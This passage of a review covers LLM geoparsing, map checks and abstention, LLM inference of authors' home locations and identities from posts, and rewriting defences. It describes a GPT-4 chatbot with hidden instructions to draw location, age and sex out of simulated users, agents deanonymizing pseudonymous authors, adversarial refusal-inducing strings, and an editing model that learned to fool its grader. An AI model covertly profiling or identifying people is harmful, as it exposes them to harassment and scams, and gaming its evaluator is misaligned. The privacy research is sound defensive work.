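The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, because One Shared Story's map was available before the test. To check for memorisation, Mioduski removed the landowners' names and ran the ensemble again. The mean error rose only from 19.2 to 20.6 km, so the model was not simply recalling a location for each owner. It could still have recognised a creek or path from the same map. All the grants were in central Virginia and all the models came from OpenAI in 2025 or earlier, so the exact errors are weak evidence of how well the method would work in other regions or with the models of late 2026.

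### How a wrong map result misled later steps

The models with map access could search Google's geocoder, restricted to Virginia and adjoining counties, and average several points. They could make up to twelve searches or calculations per grant. Mioduski found no measurable benefit from map access. GPT-4.1's mean error rose by 30%, while o4-mini's mean error fell but its median error rose. The best model, o3, might have used the geocoder better, but the final comparison did not include it with map access.

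The logs include an example of a lookup going wrong. In a trial run, o3 tried to locate a grant beside "Holloway Sw". It searched for "Holloway Branch, Blackwater Swamp", found that the county did not match, searched again for "Holloway Swamp" and averaged the points. Its final answer was about 21 km from the one it gave without the geocoder. This kind of search works only if a later step detects the wrong result.

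When no step checks the search results, a bad result affects everything after it. Mioduski calls this "cascading search bias". Suppose a summary mentions three landmarks close together, and the geocoder places two of them correctly and the third 150 km away. The average of the three points is then 50 km from the right spot. In the record Mioduski labels Grant 19, an early false match moved the answer far from the true location, while the models without map access stayed much closer.

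The geocoder did help with some grants. For land granted to Lewis Green, o3's answer without the geocoder was 9 km off, while GPT-4.1's answer with it was 1.5 km off. Whether a geocoder helps probably depends on whether the old names survive on modern maps. Geocoders greatly improved results on the toponym benchmarks, where many names are still in use and the language model had already identified the state or country. In colonial Virginia, a modern geocoder often had no correct entry and could return a similar name instead.

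### Searching from country to city

A map database can also guide the search itself. Horde-Vo and colleagues used one this way in their October 2026 study of five text encoders on the GeoVirus, LGL, TR-News and WikToR test sets. The largest encoder had 0.6 billion parameters. Unlike chat models, these encoders do not write answers or reason through the clues.

The team used gazetteer data to make a short description of each of 51,249 places. In an unrestricted search, the encoder compared the passage with every description and chose the closest match. In the hierarchical search, it started with large areas, kept the best matches and then searched the provinces and cities inside them. The table gives results for two of the stronger encoders, with the unrestricted search listed first for each.

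| Encoder and test set | Right country | Within 161 km | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, GeoVirus | 26% → 84% | 12% → 47% | 3,600 → 1,400 km |
| BGE, LGL | 27% → 71% | 22% → 35% | 1,800 → 2,500 km |
| Gemma, GeoVirus | 70% → 90% | 53% → 56% | 1,200 → 1,100 km |
| Gemma, LGL | 52% → 56% | 47% → 36% | 1,800 → 3,800 km |
| Gemma, WikToR | 49% → 68% | 46% → 43% | 2,300 → 2,700 km |

The hierarchy improved country accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons across the five encoders and four test sets. It did not consistently improve accuracy at finer scales. The share of answers within 161 km rose in ten comparisons, fell in nine and stayed the same in one.

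With Gemma on LGL, the hierarchy led to the right country slightly more often but doubled the mean error. Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that encoders represent intermediate areas such as provinces poorly, so a search that passes through them can miss a town that a direct match would have found. A wrong choice near the top also rules out every nearby place in the right country, just as an early mistake limited the later steps in Virginia. Letting the search return to rejected branches might reduce the problem. A chat model can already do this by starting a new search, though the Virginia results show that it does not always do so when needed.

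### What a map check can and cannot establish

After a model proposes a place, a program can use a map database to check whether a place of that name exists and whether it lies in the region that the text mentions. These checks catch some serious errors. A strict geocoder finds no match for the invented Kiri Kiri Prison in Auckland. A missing minus sign in the longitude moves a point in central Texas to Tibet, which any check for the United States would detect. A region check can catch more errors when the stated region is smaller. For example, the same sign error moves Brest, in Brittany, to Champagne, which a check for Brittany would reject but a check for France would accept.

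Neither check can show that the place is the one the writer meant. In the Virginia study, an older program found "St. Paul's Parish" in a land grant, looked up "St. Paul" in GeoNames and got the modern town of Saint Paul, about 400 km from the Anglican parish. The town exists and is in Virginia, so it would have passed both checks. Similarly, for the library notice, if two cities called Springfield each have a State Street, finding one on the map doesn't rule out the other.

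Zheng, Fang and Chen (2025) write in *SpatialWebAgent* that many systems accept the first match for a place name, even for a name like "Burwood", which is a suburb of both Sydney and Melbourne. Their system has a language model choose among the matches based on each one's region, and it lists all the matches so that a person can correct the choice. In a test of 100 complex descriptions, GPT-4o chose the right sequence of map operations for 87%. The test covered operations such as finding a midpoint or moving 4 km north, so a system could get them all right and still start from the wrong place.

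How much a check helps depends on the kind of mistakes the model makes. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right and the check rejects half of the wrong ones. Ninety answers pass, and 89% of them are right. If the model's mistakes are nearly always real places with the right name, the check may reject only two of the 20 wrong answers. In that case, 82% of the answers that pass are right, barely more than the original 80%.

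Gaps in the database make the check reject correct answers as well. In the example with 89%, if one in ten of the right places is missing from the database, the check discards eight right answers along with ten wrong ones. Such gaps are common for small or informal places. "Cabstand", the unlisted junction in the study by Fernando and colleagues, appears in a walking guide from New Zealand's Department of Conservation but not in GeoNames or OpenStreetMap. In 2022, Hu and colleagues reported about 12 million places in GeoNames and 23 million in OpenStreetMap, so a name missing from one may well be in the other. Searching both reduces false rejections but also returns more places with the same name to choose from.

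Databases can also disagree about where a place is. GeoNames and Wikipedia put the central point of China two degrees of longitude apart, about 180 km. A program that compared the two with a limit of 161 km would reject a correct answer. Hu and colleagues excluded 29 frequent names of this kind from their scores. A failed check may reflect a fault in the map data, so it is best treated as a reason to look again.

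### When a system should give no answer

Both kinds of check miss some wrong answers, so it would help to know when the model should give no answer. One possible signal is the spread of repeated answers. If five runs put a farm in five different counties, the model probably cannot locate it. Fernando and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model gave museums no measure of uncertainty, suggest using this spread in future work. Mioduski had five answers for every grant in the Virginia study but did not report whether grants with widely spread answers had larger errors.

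A model can repeat the same error many times, so a small spread in its answers does not prove that they are accurate. In the Innsbruck test, which used only one monument, Gemini's 100 answers varied by about 18 metres from north to south but were centred 316 metres from the monument. GPT-4o's answers varied by about 153 metres but were closer to the monument on average. A system that selected the more consistent model would have selected the less accurate one.

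Agreement between different models is informative but has similar limits. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs in the first set, and 90.9% of those answers were right. On the other 681 pairs, the vote was right 63% of the time. A system that answered only when all nine agreed would raise its accuracy from 72% to 91%, but it would answer only 32% of the pairs. About one in eleven of its answers would still be wrong, whereas nine independent models of that quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

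*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes how to set the uncertainty threshold above which a system gives no answer. The system calculates an uncertainty score for each sample case. For locations, this could be the greatest distance between repeated answers. With 99 samples and a target coverage of 80%, the threshold is the 80th smallest score. The system answers a new case only if its score is at or below that threshold. If new cases resemble the samples, it will answer at least 80% of them on average.

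This guarantee covers how often the system answers but not its accuracy, which improves only if the uncertain cases are also the ones the model gets wrong. The paper warns that agreement between repeated answers is often too weak a signal on its own. Signals from inside the model may work better, but users of commercial chatbots often can't access them.

A system can also give a broader answer instead of none. In one test in *GPSBench* (2026), models had to name places from their coordinates. They missed the city in 92.7% of cases but still named the right country in 80.4% of those, and their overall accuracy for countries was 82%. Geoparsing goes from text to coordinates, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But if a system's repeated answers agree on the country and differ on the city, naming only the country is more accurate than guessing a city and more useful than giving no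 answer.

Developers need to test whatever rule their system uses on the kind of text it will receive. A threshold set on news articles may be much too loose for forum posts, where a model's repeated answers could agree just as closely but be wrong far more often.

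## Experiments on inferring where people live from their posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) includes a comment from a discussion about commuting, in which someone complains about a nasty intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The researchers invented the comment, modelling it on real posts, to avoid exposing anyone. It contains no place name, so a geoparser would return nothing, but GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make some right turns, called hook turns, from the left-hand lane to keep clear of trams.

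These experiments test whether a model can infer an author's undisclosed home area, rather than a place that the text names. "Hook turn" links the comment to Melbourne, but a tourist could also get stuck behind one. The word "commute" suggests that the writer travels there regularly, though they may live in a town outside the city. Researchers use the term attribute inference for deducing a personal fact about an author, such as home city, age or occupation, from their writing.

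### Why a correct city is not an address

Suppose a system correctly infers that the author of some posts lives in Melbourne, is about 47 and teaches at a secondary school. The anonymity set, the group of people who still fit, then has this size:

people left = population × share in the age band × share of that age band in the occupation

Staab's team counted an age as correct if it was within five years of the true age, so the range here is 42 to 52. Melbourne's population is rounded, and the other shares are invented.

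| Known about the author | Share who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne | | 5,000,000 |
| Aged 42 to 52 | 14% | 700,000 |
| Teaches at a secondary school | 1% | 7,000 |
| Plays the bagpipes | 0.1% | 7 |

City, age and occupation together still match seven thousand teachers, too many to identify anyone's address. Adding a single unusual hobby reduces the group to seven. The same facts reveal much more in a small place. In Springfield, Maine, which has about 300 inhabitants, the first three rows would leave 0.4 people, so a teacher of that age is probably the only one in town.

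The calculation also assumes that every inference is right. In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.2% of locations, 78.3% of ages and 71.6% of occupations. If those errors are independent, all three inferences are right only 48% of the time, and in the other cases the author isn't among the 7,000.

More precise facts shrink the group much faster. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87% of Americans. A ZIP code has very roughly 10,000 residents, and there are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date over 80 years, so for most residents, no one else in their ZIP code has the same combination. The models in these experiments usually infer a city and an approximate age, which is far less specific.

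Knowing an author's city can still help someone find the author's address. If the city helps them work out the author's name, they may be able to look up the address in public records such as American voter rolls.

### The experiment on 520 Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues started from more than a billion Reddit posts written between 2012 and early 2016. They kept comments from 381 forums, which left about 1.6 million users, and drew profiles at random from these. The final set had 520 profiles with 5,814 comments. Team members read each profile and recorded up to eight facts, including where the person lived. For each fact, they rated how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for difficult cases. The nine language models tested received only the comments and their dates.

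GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label for 86.2% of locations and about 85% of all facts. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 66% on all facts, and the smallest scored 51%.

The team then ran the comments through a commercial anonymising tool from Microsoft, which masked every place, address, organisation, event, date and number it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%. The next table groups the results for location and the other facts the tool was supposed to hide, such as age and occupation, by how hard each fact was for the human labellers to infer.

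| How the labellers found the fact | Original text | Masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| Easy to deduce | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| Some reasoning needed | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| Web search needed | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| Web search and considerable effort needed | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Masking helped most with facts that people had stated outright and least with the hardest ones, where the clue was often a habit or a turn of phrase. But GPT-4 still recovered 44% of the facts stated outright, either because the tool missed some of the explicit statements or because other comments in the same profile revealed the same facts. The published figures do not separate these explanations. GPT-4's 55% accuracy on location after masking is therefore strong evidence that this kind of masking fails, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 can infer a home city without any place names. Newer defences rewrite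 the whole text instead of masking single words.

Another experiment tested whether a chatbot could draw personal details out of users in conversation. For ethical reasons, the team used simulated users instead of real people. One copy of GPT-4 acted as a friendly conversation partner with hidden instructions to find out the user's location, age and sex, and another copy played the user. The chatbot got the location right in 60.3% of 224 conversations. The simulated users were told not to state their location openly, but also to be specific and to let their answers strongly reflect their profile. Real people may be vaguer, or may say where they live. The conversations also used only 20 user profiles, so the result shows that such a chatbot is feasible but gives only a rough idea of how well it would work.

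The models rarely refused the profiling task. OpenAI's and Meta's models refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8%, and Google's refused 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

### What the 86% measures

The choice of the 381 forums made locations easier to infer. The team picked forums whose users were likely to reveal personal facts, and well over a hundred are named after a city, state or country. The models did not see the forum names, but people in a Houston forum tend to write about Houston. The labellers were also instructed to build a set of profiles that contained personal facts, so profiles that revealed none were probably excluded.

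Even in this set, the labellers recorded a location for only 251 of the 520 people, and were at least "quite certain" of 232. GPT-4's 86.2% accuracy means it got 200 of those 232 right, or 38% of all 520 profiles. It may have located some of the others too, but there was no label to check against. Of the 251 locations, 57% were stated outright or easy to deduce.

The labels are also readers' judgments, since nobody asked the Reddit users where they lived. If a labeller and GPT-4 drew the same wrong conclusion from a comment, the answer counted as correct. A second labeller checked about a quarter of the data. Where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 facts, and most of the disagreements were small, such as "Boston" versus "Massachusetts". Their agreement makes a misreading less likely, but both readers could still miss that a user was joking or had moved.

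Labellers entered the most exact location they could deduce, so the precision required for a correct answer varied. If they wrote "Vancouver" and the model answered "Canada", the team classed the answer as less precise and left it out of the 86.2%. If they could deduce only "United Kingdom" and the model answered "London, UK", the answer counted as correct, although nobody had established that the person lived in London. The paper does not report how many labels were cities and how many were larger areas. It also gives no distances, so the score can't be compared with accuracy within 161 km (100 miles), the measure in most toponym studies, or with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues reached at that distance in 2010.

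The automatic scoring may have accepted some wrong answers. A guess counted as a match if its spelling was at least 0.75 similar to the label on a standard scale from 0 to 1, and "Portland, Maine" and "Portland, Oregon" score about 0.89. GPT-4 itself judged the guesses that failed the spelling test, and a person reviewed those that still did not match, so the procedure was better at recovering correct guesses than at catching wrong ones.

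Because the posts were old and public, the models may also have seen them in training. The team gave most of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and found that they could reproduce almost none of the endings, apart from a few well-known jokes and links. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear how well the result applies to the way people post in 2026.

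The test was in some ways harder than a real attempt, because most profiles were under about 700 words and the models had neither the forum names nor web search. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026. The 86% is probably too high for a typical Reddit user with a short history, but it may be too low for one who writes a lot and whose posts a current model can read in full.

### Newer tests of attribute inference

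The Reddit profiles were private data, so Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, from the same group, built *SynthPAI* as a substitute that others could use. They had language models play 300 invented people, who wrote more than 7,800 comments in discussion threads. GPT-4 correctly inferred the current location of more than 80% of these people, close to its score on the real posts, and masking again lowered its accuracy only modestly. Readers who tried to tell the invented comments from real ones were correct about half the time. The comments therefore sound realistic, but a model told to play a resident of Tokyo may still drop more hints about Tokyo than a real resident would.

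Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, returned to real accounts, using a system of four cooperating agents called AutoProfiler. For 250 Reddit users with an average of 857 comments each, it produced an average of 86 personal facts per user. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of these facts and found that all those the system had rated as high-confidence were correct. As in the earlier experiment, though, this check relied on people reading the posts.

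It is less clear that AutoProfiler's added complexity helps. Du's team found that it clearly outperformed the single-prompt method of Staab and colleagues on the invented posts. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and found almost no difference, 88.3% against 88.7% over eight kinds of facts. Their own system, which records the posts behind each inference, scored 86.7%. The scoring for all three figures was more lenient than in 2023 because Khan's team accepted a correct broader region, so "Australia" would count for someone in Melbourne.

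Khan and colleagues used the record of sources to test how much the inferences depended on particular posts. For 30 invented users whose facts the system had inferred correctly, they deleted the posts it had cited. The success rate fell from 100% to 66%, but only to 81% when they deleted the same number of posts at random. Location was among the facts with the largest drops, which suggests that inferring it often depends on a few revealing comments. A person with a long posting history may have made the same kind of comment many times, so deleting a few would help less.

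Newer small models can also make these inferences. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) tested ten open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 525 synthetic examples from the 2023 study. Recent models mostly did better than the Llama 2 versions. Size did not reliably predict performance across model families, and Google's Gemma 4 beat a larger Qwen model. However, Gemma 4 also graded the free-text answers, including its own, and correct but imprecise answers earned half a point.

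Some researchers deliberately infer only coarse locations. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) describes a trained model that estimates a Reddit user's home state or country from word use, choice of forums and posting times. If the evidence for a state is weak, the model keeps the broader label. Its developers also tested it with explicit place mentions removed, to see how much it relied on people stating where they live. An American state usually contains millions of people, so correctly inferring someone's state reveals little about them by itself.

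### From a profile to a name

Several studies in 2026 tried to identify authors, not just infer facts about them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary chatbots and web search to study interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific published work, which in some cases identified the interviewee.

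Lermen's team needed accounts whose owners they could verify, so they chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their account to a LinkedIn page. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to identify each person. They also tested two groups of Reddit users and 33 of the scientists' interviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues studied search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 and a set of ChatGPT conversations. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), Wen and Li generated 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people, so that they knew the right answer in every case.

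| Study | Material | Cases | People correctly named | Share of named answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News profiles | 338 | 226 (67%) | 90% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 72% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Career discussions on Reddit | 36 | 9 (25%) | 90% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 82% |
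| Ko and colleagues | AOL search histories | 40 | 10 | not reported |
| Ko and colleagues | ChatGPT conversations | 30 | 1 | not reported |
| Wen and Li | Invented interviews | 822 | 47–48% (five best set-ups) | 89–97% for confident answers of six set-ups |

These percentages do not estimate the risk to an average user. The Hacker News users had chosen to reveal who they were, and Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The people behind the invented interviews had all answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. Ko's team picked 40 AOL histories in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred. The team's ChatGPT conversations came from a group of at most 12 people, though the agent did not know this and had to search the open web. The career discussions are perhaps the most ordinary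 material in the table. The agent named only a quarter of those users, probably because most comments were about generic software work.

Nobody removed location from the profiles and ran the agents again, so location's contribution is unknown. The descriptions suggest that it serves mainly as an early filter. In the one successful ChatGPT case, coarse location and workplace clues defined a broad group, and the person's role, research topic, publications and career dates then narrowed that group to one person. Lermen's team treated a city as a distinctive trait and a country as too common to be useful. Knowing that someone lives in Melbourne cuts 8 billion people to 5 million, a factor of 1,600, while the teacher's age and occupation together cut the group by a factor of only about 700. For the scientists, however, a description of their research was often distinctive enough without any location.

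Web search made a large difference here too. Without it, three of the models that Wen and Li tested still named 15% to 28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training, which suggests that many of these people were fairly well known. With search, the agents identified the right person more than 88% of the time when that person appeared anywhere in the results. Masking names offered little protection. In a sample of interviews that the agents had identified, at least one agent still succeeded on 85.3% after masking, though any single agent would have succeeded on fewer.

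The agents' own confidence was a useful guide in some set-ups. For six of them, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised the share of right answers from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. This did not work for every model, and there was a right answer to find for every interview. Many real authors have no public profile that an agent could find, and any name it gives for them is wrong. Lermen's team express the effect with a formula, here in simpler symbols:

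precision = m × r / (m × r + m × w + (1 − m) × f)

The share of the agent's answers that are right depends on how many authors can be found. Suppose that when an author can be found, the agent names the right person 50% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and that when an author can't be found, it still names somebody 5% of the time. Then 91% of the names it gives are right if every author can be found, but only 50% are right if one in ten can be.

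An attacker can set a stricter threshold to compensate. Lermen's team estimate that if only one author in 10,000 were findable, one version of their method would still identify at least 9% of the findable authors at 90% precision. That would require the method to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the authors who aren't findable. The test included only 5,000 of these, far too few to measure a rate that low.

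### Whether low cost changes the risk

Two people took a week, or 112 hours of work, to label the 520 Reddit profiles, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 labelled them in 27.5 minutes for about $20. Staab's team therefore describe the model as 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Much of the speed advantage came from running eight requests at once; one at a time, GPT-4 would have been about 30 times faster. The labellers also had to score certainty and difficulty, which an investigator would not need to do. The saving is still very large, and Du and colleagues report a similar one, with agents 120 times faster and 50 times cheaper than human profilers.

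One response is that language models change little, because investigators could always do the same work. The researchers largely accept that premise. Lermen's team write that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise. The Reddit experiment could hardly have shown models inferring more than people can, because people had worked out the answers it counted as correct. Automatic estimates of home cities also date back to at least 2010, when they were based on word counts.

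Lermen's team tested an automatic method for matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts among 89,000 candidates. At a setting where 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. A person could have made any one of these matches, but making hundreds of them was beyond earlier inexpensive programs.

The effort and expense of identifying people used to protect them. Lermen's team call this protection "practical obscurity", and Ko and colleagues describe the expertise and labour that re-identification used to require as a practical privacy barrier. Most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe because finding them was not worth anyone's time. At the labellers' speed, profiling all 1.6 million users in the Reddit pool would take about 190 working years and cost $7 million, compared with about $60,000 using GPT-4 at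 its 2023 price. Finding people's names has also become cheap. The Hacker News agent cost between $1 and $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 for each correct name, for work that Lermen's team estimate could take an investigator hours.

The agent's answers are cheap, but some are wrong, and checking each one takes time. In the Hacker News test, the agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each name at $20 an hour, that would add $5 per name, more than the agent itself costs. The agent therefore saves the most money for someone who doesn't mind errors, such as a scammer sending thousands of personalised messages or a harasser who skips the check. A wrong name could harm someone who never wrote the posts.

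Language models thus mostly make it cheaper to infer what older methods could already infer, but the lower cost itself increases the risk. The risk changes least for people who already have a determined and well-funded pursuer, because cost never protected them much. For everyone else, cost was a large part of the protection. The experiments show that cost no longer rules out misuse, but none of them measures how often it happens.

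## Tests of protection: user awareness, rewriting and model refusals

To keep their home city out of a post, writers must notice which words reveal it and change them without spoiling the post. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do both. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) In June and July 2025, 240 American adults each read four short comments from SynthPAI, the collection of posts by invented people. The team had picked 32 comments, each of which let a model infer one of eight facts about the writer, such as location, age or occupation.

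### How well people spot and remove clues

Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of the eight facts, and they rated the correct one as likely or very likely 48% of the time. Wang and colleagues put chance at 40%, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. But someone who guessed blindly and never chose the middle rating would score 50%, so the 48% alone is not evidence of skill. A second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the other seven facts, averaged 0.58, so participants probably had some skill, though not much.

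Location was the easiest fact to spot, at 67%. Participants may have done well partly because they suspected anything geographical, since many also chose location when a comment revealed only the writer's place of birth.

The team then told participants what the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent that inference. The team gave the same task to ChatGPT and to Rescriber, a tool that finds explicit personal details and replaces them with placeholders or vaguer words. A model then tried to infer the fact from each rewritten comment.

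| Rewritten by | Rewrites that blocked the inference |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, with vaguer words | 12% |

Rescriber was not designed for indirect clues, and its scores cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. Across all the comments, its scores would be about 19% and 9%. ChatGPT's 50% is probably 16 of the 32 comments, so a different selection of comments could change its lead considerably.

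The participants' 28% success rate overstates in one respect how well people protect themselves, because participants were told which fact each comment revealed and writers in real life are not. If people notice a location clue 67% of the time and then fix it 28% of the time, they protect about 19% of the comments that reveal where they live. This estimate assumes that location is as hard to hide as the other facts, but the study doesn't report whether it is.

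The successful rewrites changed the revealing detail, not just the wording around it. One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich, since few palaces have such a story. One participant succeeded by writing about a "local ghost story spot", changing the monarch to a man and dropping "ornate". In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common strategy but succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 67% for replacing a detail with something more general. The team had tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in this sample, so the ranking of the strategies is more informative than the percentages.

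A survey of this kind can't show how people behave when they post. The comments were about fictional strangers, and the questions alerted participants to the risk. Participants also had no readers to inform or amuse, so they lost nothing by deleting an interesting detail. Each comment was also presented on its own, not among other posts as in a real account.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chats and found more curiosity than distress. Wang and colleagues had expected people to worry more about inferences that concerned them personally. Most participants found at least one inference uncomfortable. Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's provider doing so. People who agree to share their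 chat history with researchers may be unusually relaxed about privacy, and the researchers did not ask how participants would feel about a stranger using the inferences to find their home.

### Clues that remain without place names

Deleting a city's name from a text leaves many other clues to the location. The local word for a bread roll can narrow a writer's home to part of a country, and a haircut priced in Swiss francs points to Switzerland or Liechtenstein. Mentioning a street closed for an annual festival may place the writer in a single town on a known date. Local customs can also reveal a location, as the hook turn did for Melbourne.

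Ordinary clues like these can be revealing when combined. The software that masked names in Wen and Li's invented interviews changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in plain phrases with few names to mask, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of years.

### How model-guided rewriting works

In 2025, Staab and colleagues proposed using language models to protect text from inference by other language models. One model, acting as the attacker, infers what it can about the writer and explains which words led to each inference. An editing model then makes those words more general. The cycle repeats until the attacker can infer nothing or a set number of rounds is reached.

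Suppose someone in Saltmere, an invented cathedral city on the English coast, writes the first sentence below. In the first round, the attacker names the street. In the second, it looks for a cathedral city with a Herring Fair and finds only one. In the third, the pound sign and the fishing festival still suggest the British coast. The numbers of people are also invented.

| Text | Narrowest place a model could infer | People who fit | What the latest edit loses |
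|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane is shut for the Herring Fair again, so the dog and I walk round by the cathedral for our £4 coffee. | Street | 200 | |
| Our street is shut for the Herring Fair again, so the dog and I walk round by the cathedral for our £4 coffee. | City | 90,000 | Which road to avoid |
| Our street is shut for a fishing festival again, so the dog and I walk round through town for our £4 coffee. | Coastal region | 3 million | Which event it is, and the route |
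| Our street is shut for an event again, so the dog and I walk another way for our coffee. | None | Most English speakers with a dog | The price and the kind of festival |

A tool that removes only place names would stop after the first edit, when the city is still easy to infer. The last version hides the region, but a neighbour could not use it to find out which road is closed. It would still be adequate if the writer only wanted to complain. Since the writer knows which purpose matters, it makes sense to let them choose when to stop.

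The attacker checks only the text it receives. If the same person mentioned the Herring Fair in another post last year, a reader of both posts could still find the city.

### How much rewriting reduces accuracy

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) also gave the editing model a list of the words that most influence a small model's inference and a step-by-step account of how the attacker reached its conclusion. They tested the method on the synthetic examples from the 2023 study by Staab and colleagues. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 got the location right for 73.6% of the original texts and 6.9% of the rewritten ones, consistent with 53 and 5 texts out of 72.

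Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is a weak attacker by current standards. The team also tested stronger attackers but published only their average accuracy over all eight facts. When GPT-4o did the rewriting, accuracy fell from 71% to 27% with GPT-4o as the attacker and from 68% to 24% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original method of Staab and colleagues brought both down to 26%, so the two aids made little difference here. They helped more when the weaker GPT-3.5 did the rewriting.

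On real Reddit comments, rewriting reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 79% to 30%. The test probably covered only about 70 facts, since all its percentages are multiples of one-seventieth.

A model also scored the rewritten texts on whether they were readable, kept the original meaning and avoided invented content. The new method scored 87 out of 100 against the original method's 88 in one comparison, and 81 against 92 in another. The paper is inconsistent about which model wrote the texts in the first comparison, so it is uncertain exactly how much the extra privacy reduces text quality.

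The second half of the defence adds to the text a string of characters that makes an attacking model begin its answer with a refusal. A program finds the string by trial and error, changing random pieces and keeping the changes that make words such as "I cannot" more likely. On four open-weight models, the string alone cut average accuracy to between 0% and 6.5%. The search requires the model's internal probabilities, so the team could not use it on GPT-4o or Gemini. The string also leaves every clue in the text, so a person can still read them all.

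Yan and colleagues tested this string against attackers who expect it. When the attacker cut off the last few characters, the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model rose from 2% to 27%. When GPT-4o cleaned up the text first, accuracy was 24% for Llama 2 and 34% for Llama 3.1, compared with 54% and 57% for undefended text. Simple countermeasures therefore undo a large part of the protection. The team reports no similar test of the rewriting, which should be harder to reverse because it removes the clue.

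A writer who uses a commercial chatbot to rewrite private text for protection must first send that text to a company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that instead does all the rewriting on the writer's own computer. They tested it on 723 ordinary SynthPAI comments and 500 harder texts whose clues lie in the context. They used GLM-5, a much stronger model, both as the attacker and to score how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1.

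| Method | Ordinary texts: location right | Meaning kept | Hard texts: location right | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47% | 1.00 | 89% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 36% | 0.94 | 80% | 0.90 |
| Guided rewriting, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 0.76 | 22% | 0.68 |
| Guided rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 0.75 | 22% | 0.72 |
| GRASP, on the writer's computer | 5% | 0.61 | 21% | 0.48 |

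All three rewriting methods protect location far better than masking, but GLM-5 still correctly located about one in five of the hard texts after rewriting. For location alone, the local model has little advantage over the commercial ones and loses more of the meaning. It is better at hiding facts such as age and education, which the rewriting was also meant to protect. A method that protected only location could probably change less of each text.

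Their training experiments also show why the choice of attacker matters. In one variant, they rewarded the editing model whenever the small attacker guessed wrong. The editing model learned to keep the clues and disguise them just enough to mislead that attacker. GLM-5 correctly interpreted many of the disguised clues and got 43% of the facts in the hard texts right, compared with 38% under the normal training, which penalised any confident guess. A writer who checks a rewrite with the same model that produced it could be falsely reassured for the same reason.

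Photographs need other defences, such as edits to small local details. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used such edits to cut the share of outdoor photos that Gemini 3 Flash located to within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8%.

### Attackers that can search the web

Neither of these text defences was tested against an attacker with web search, which made a large difference in the experiments on naming authors. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested several defences against such attackers, but it measured whether an agent could name a person, not whether it could find a location. The tests used 53 of the interviews published by Anthropic, each of which an earlier attack had linked to a specific person.

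Their own method begins with a web-search model that looks for details likely to identify the interviewee, beyond standard facts such as age and city. A second step marks the risky phrases, and a third writes several replacements and selects the version that reveals the least. The last column of the table gives the share of links between an interviewee's background and their views that another model could still recover.

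| Method | Named by GPT-5.1 | Named by GPT-5.4 mini | Named by Gemini 3 Flash | Information kept |
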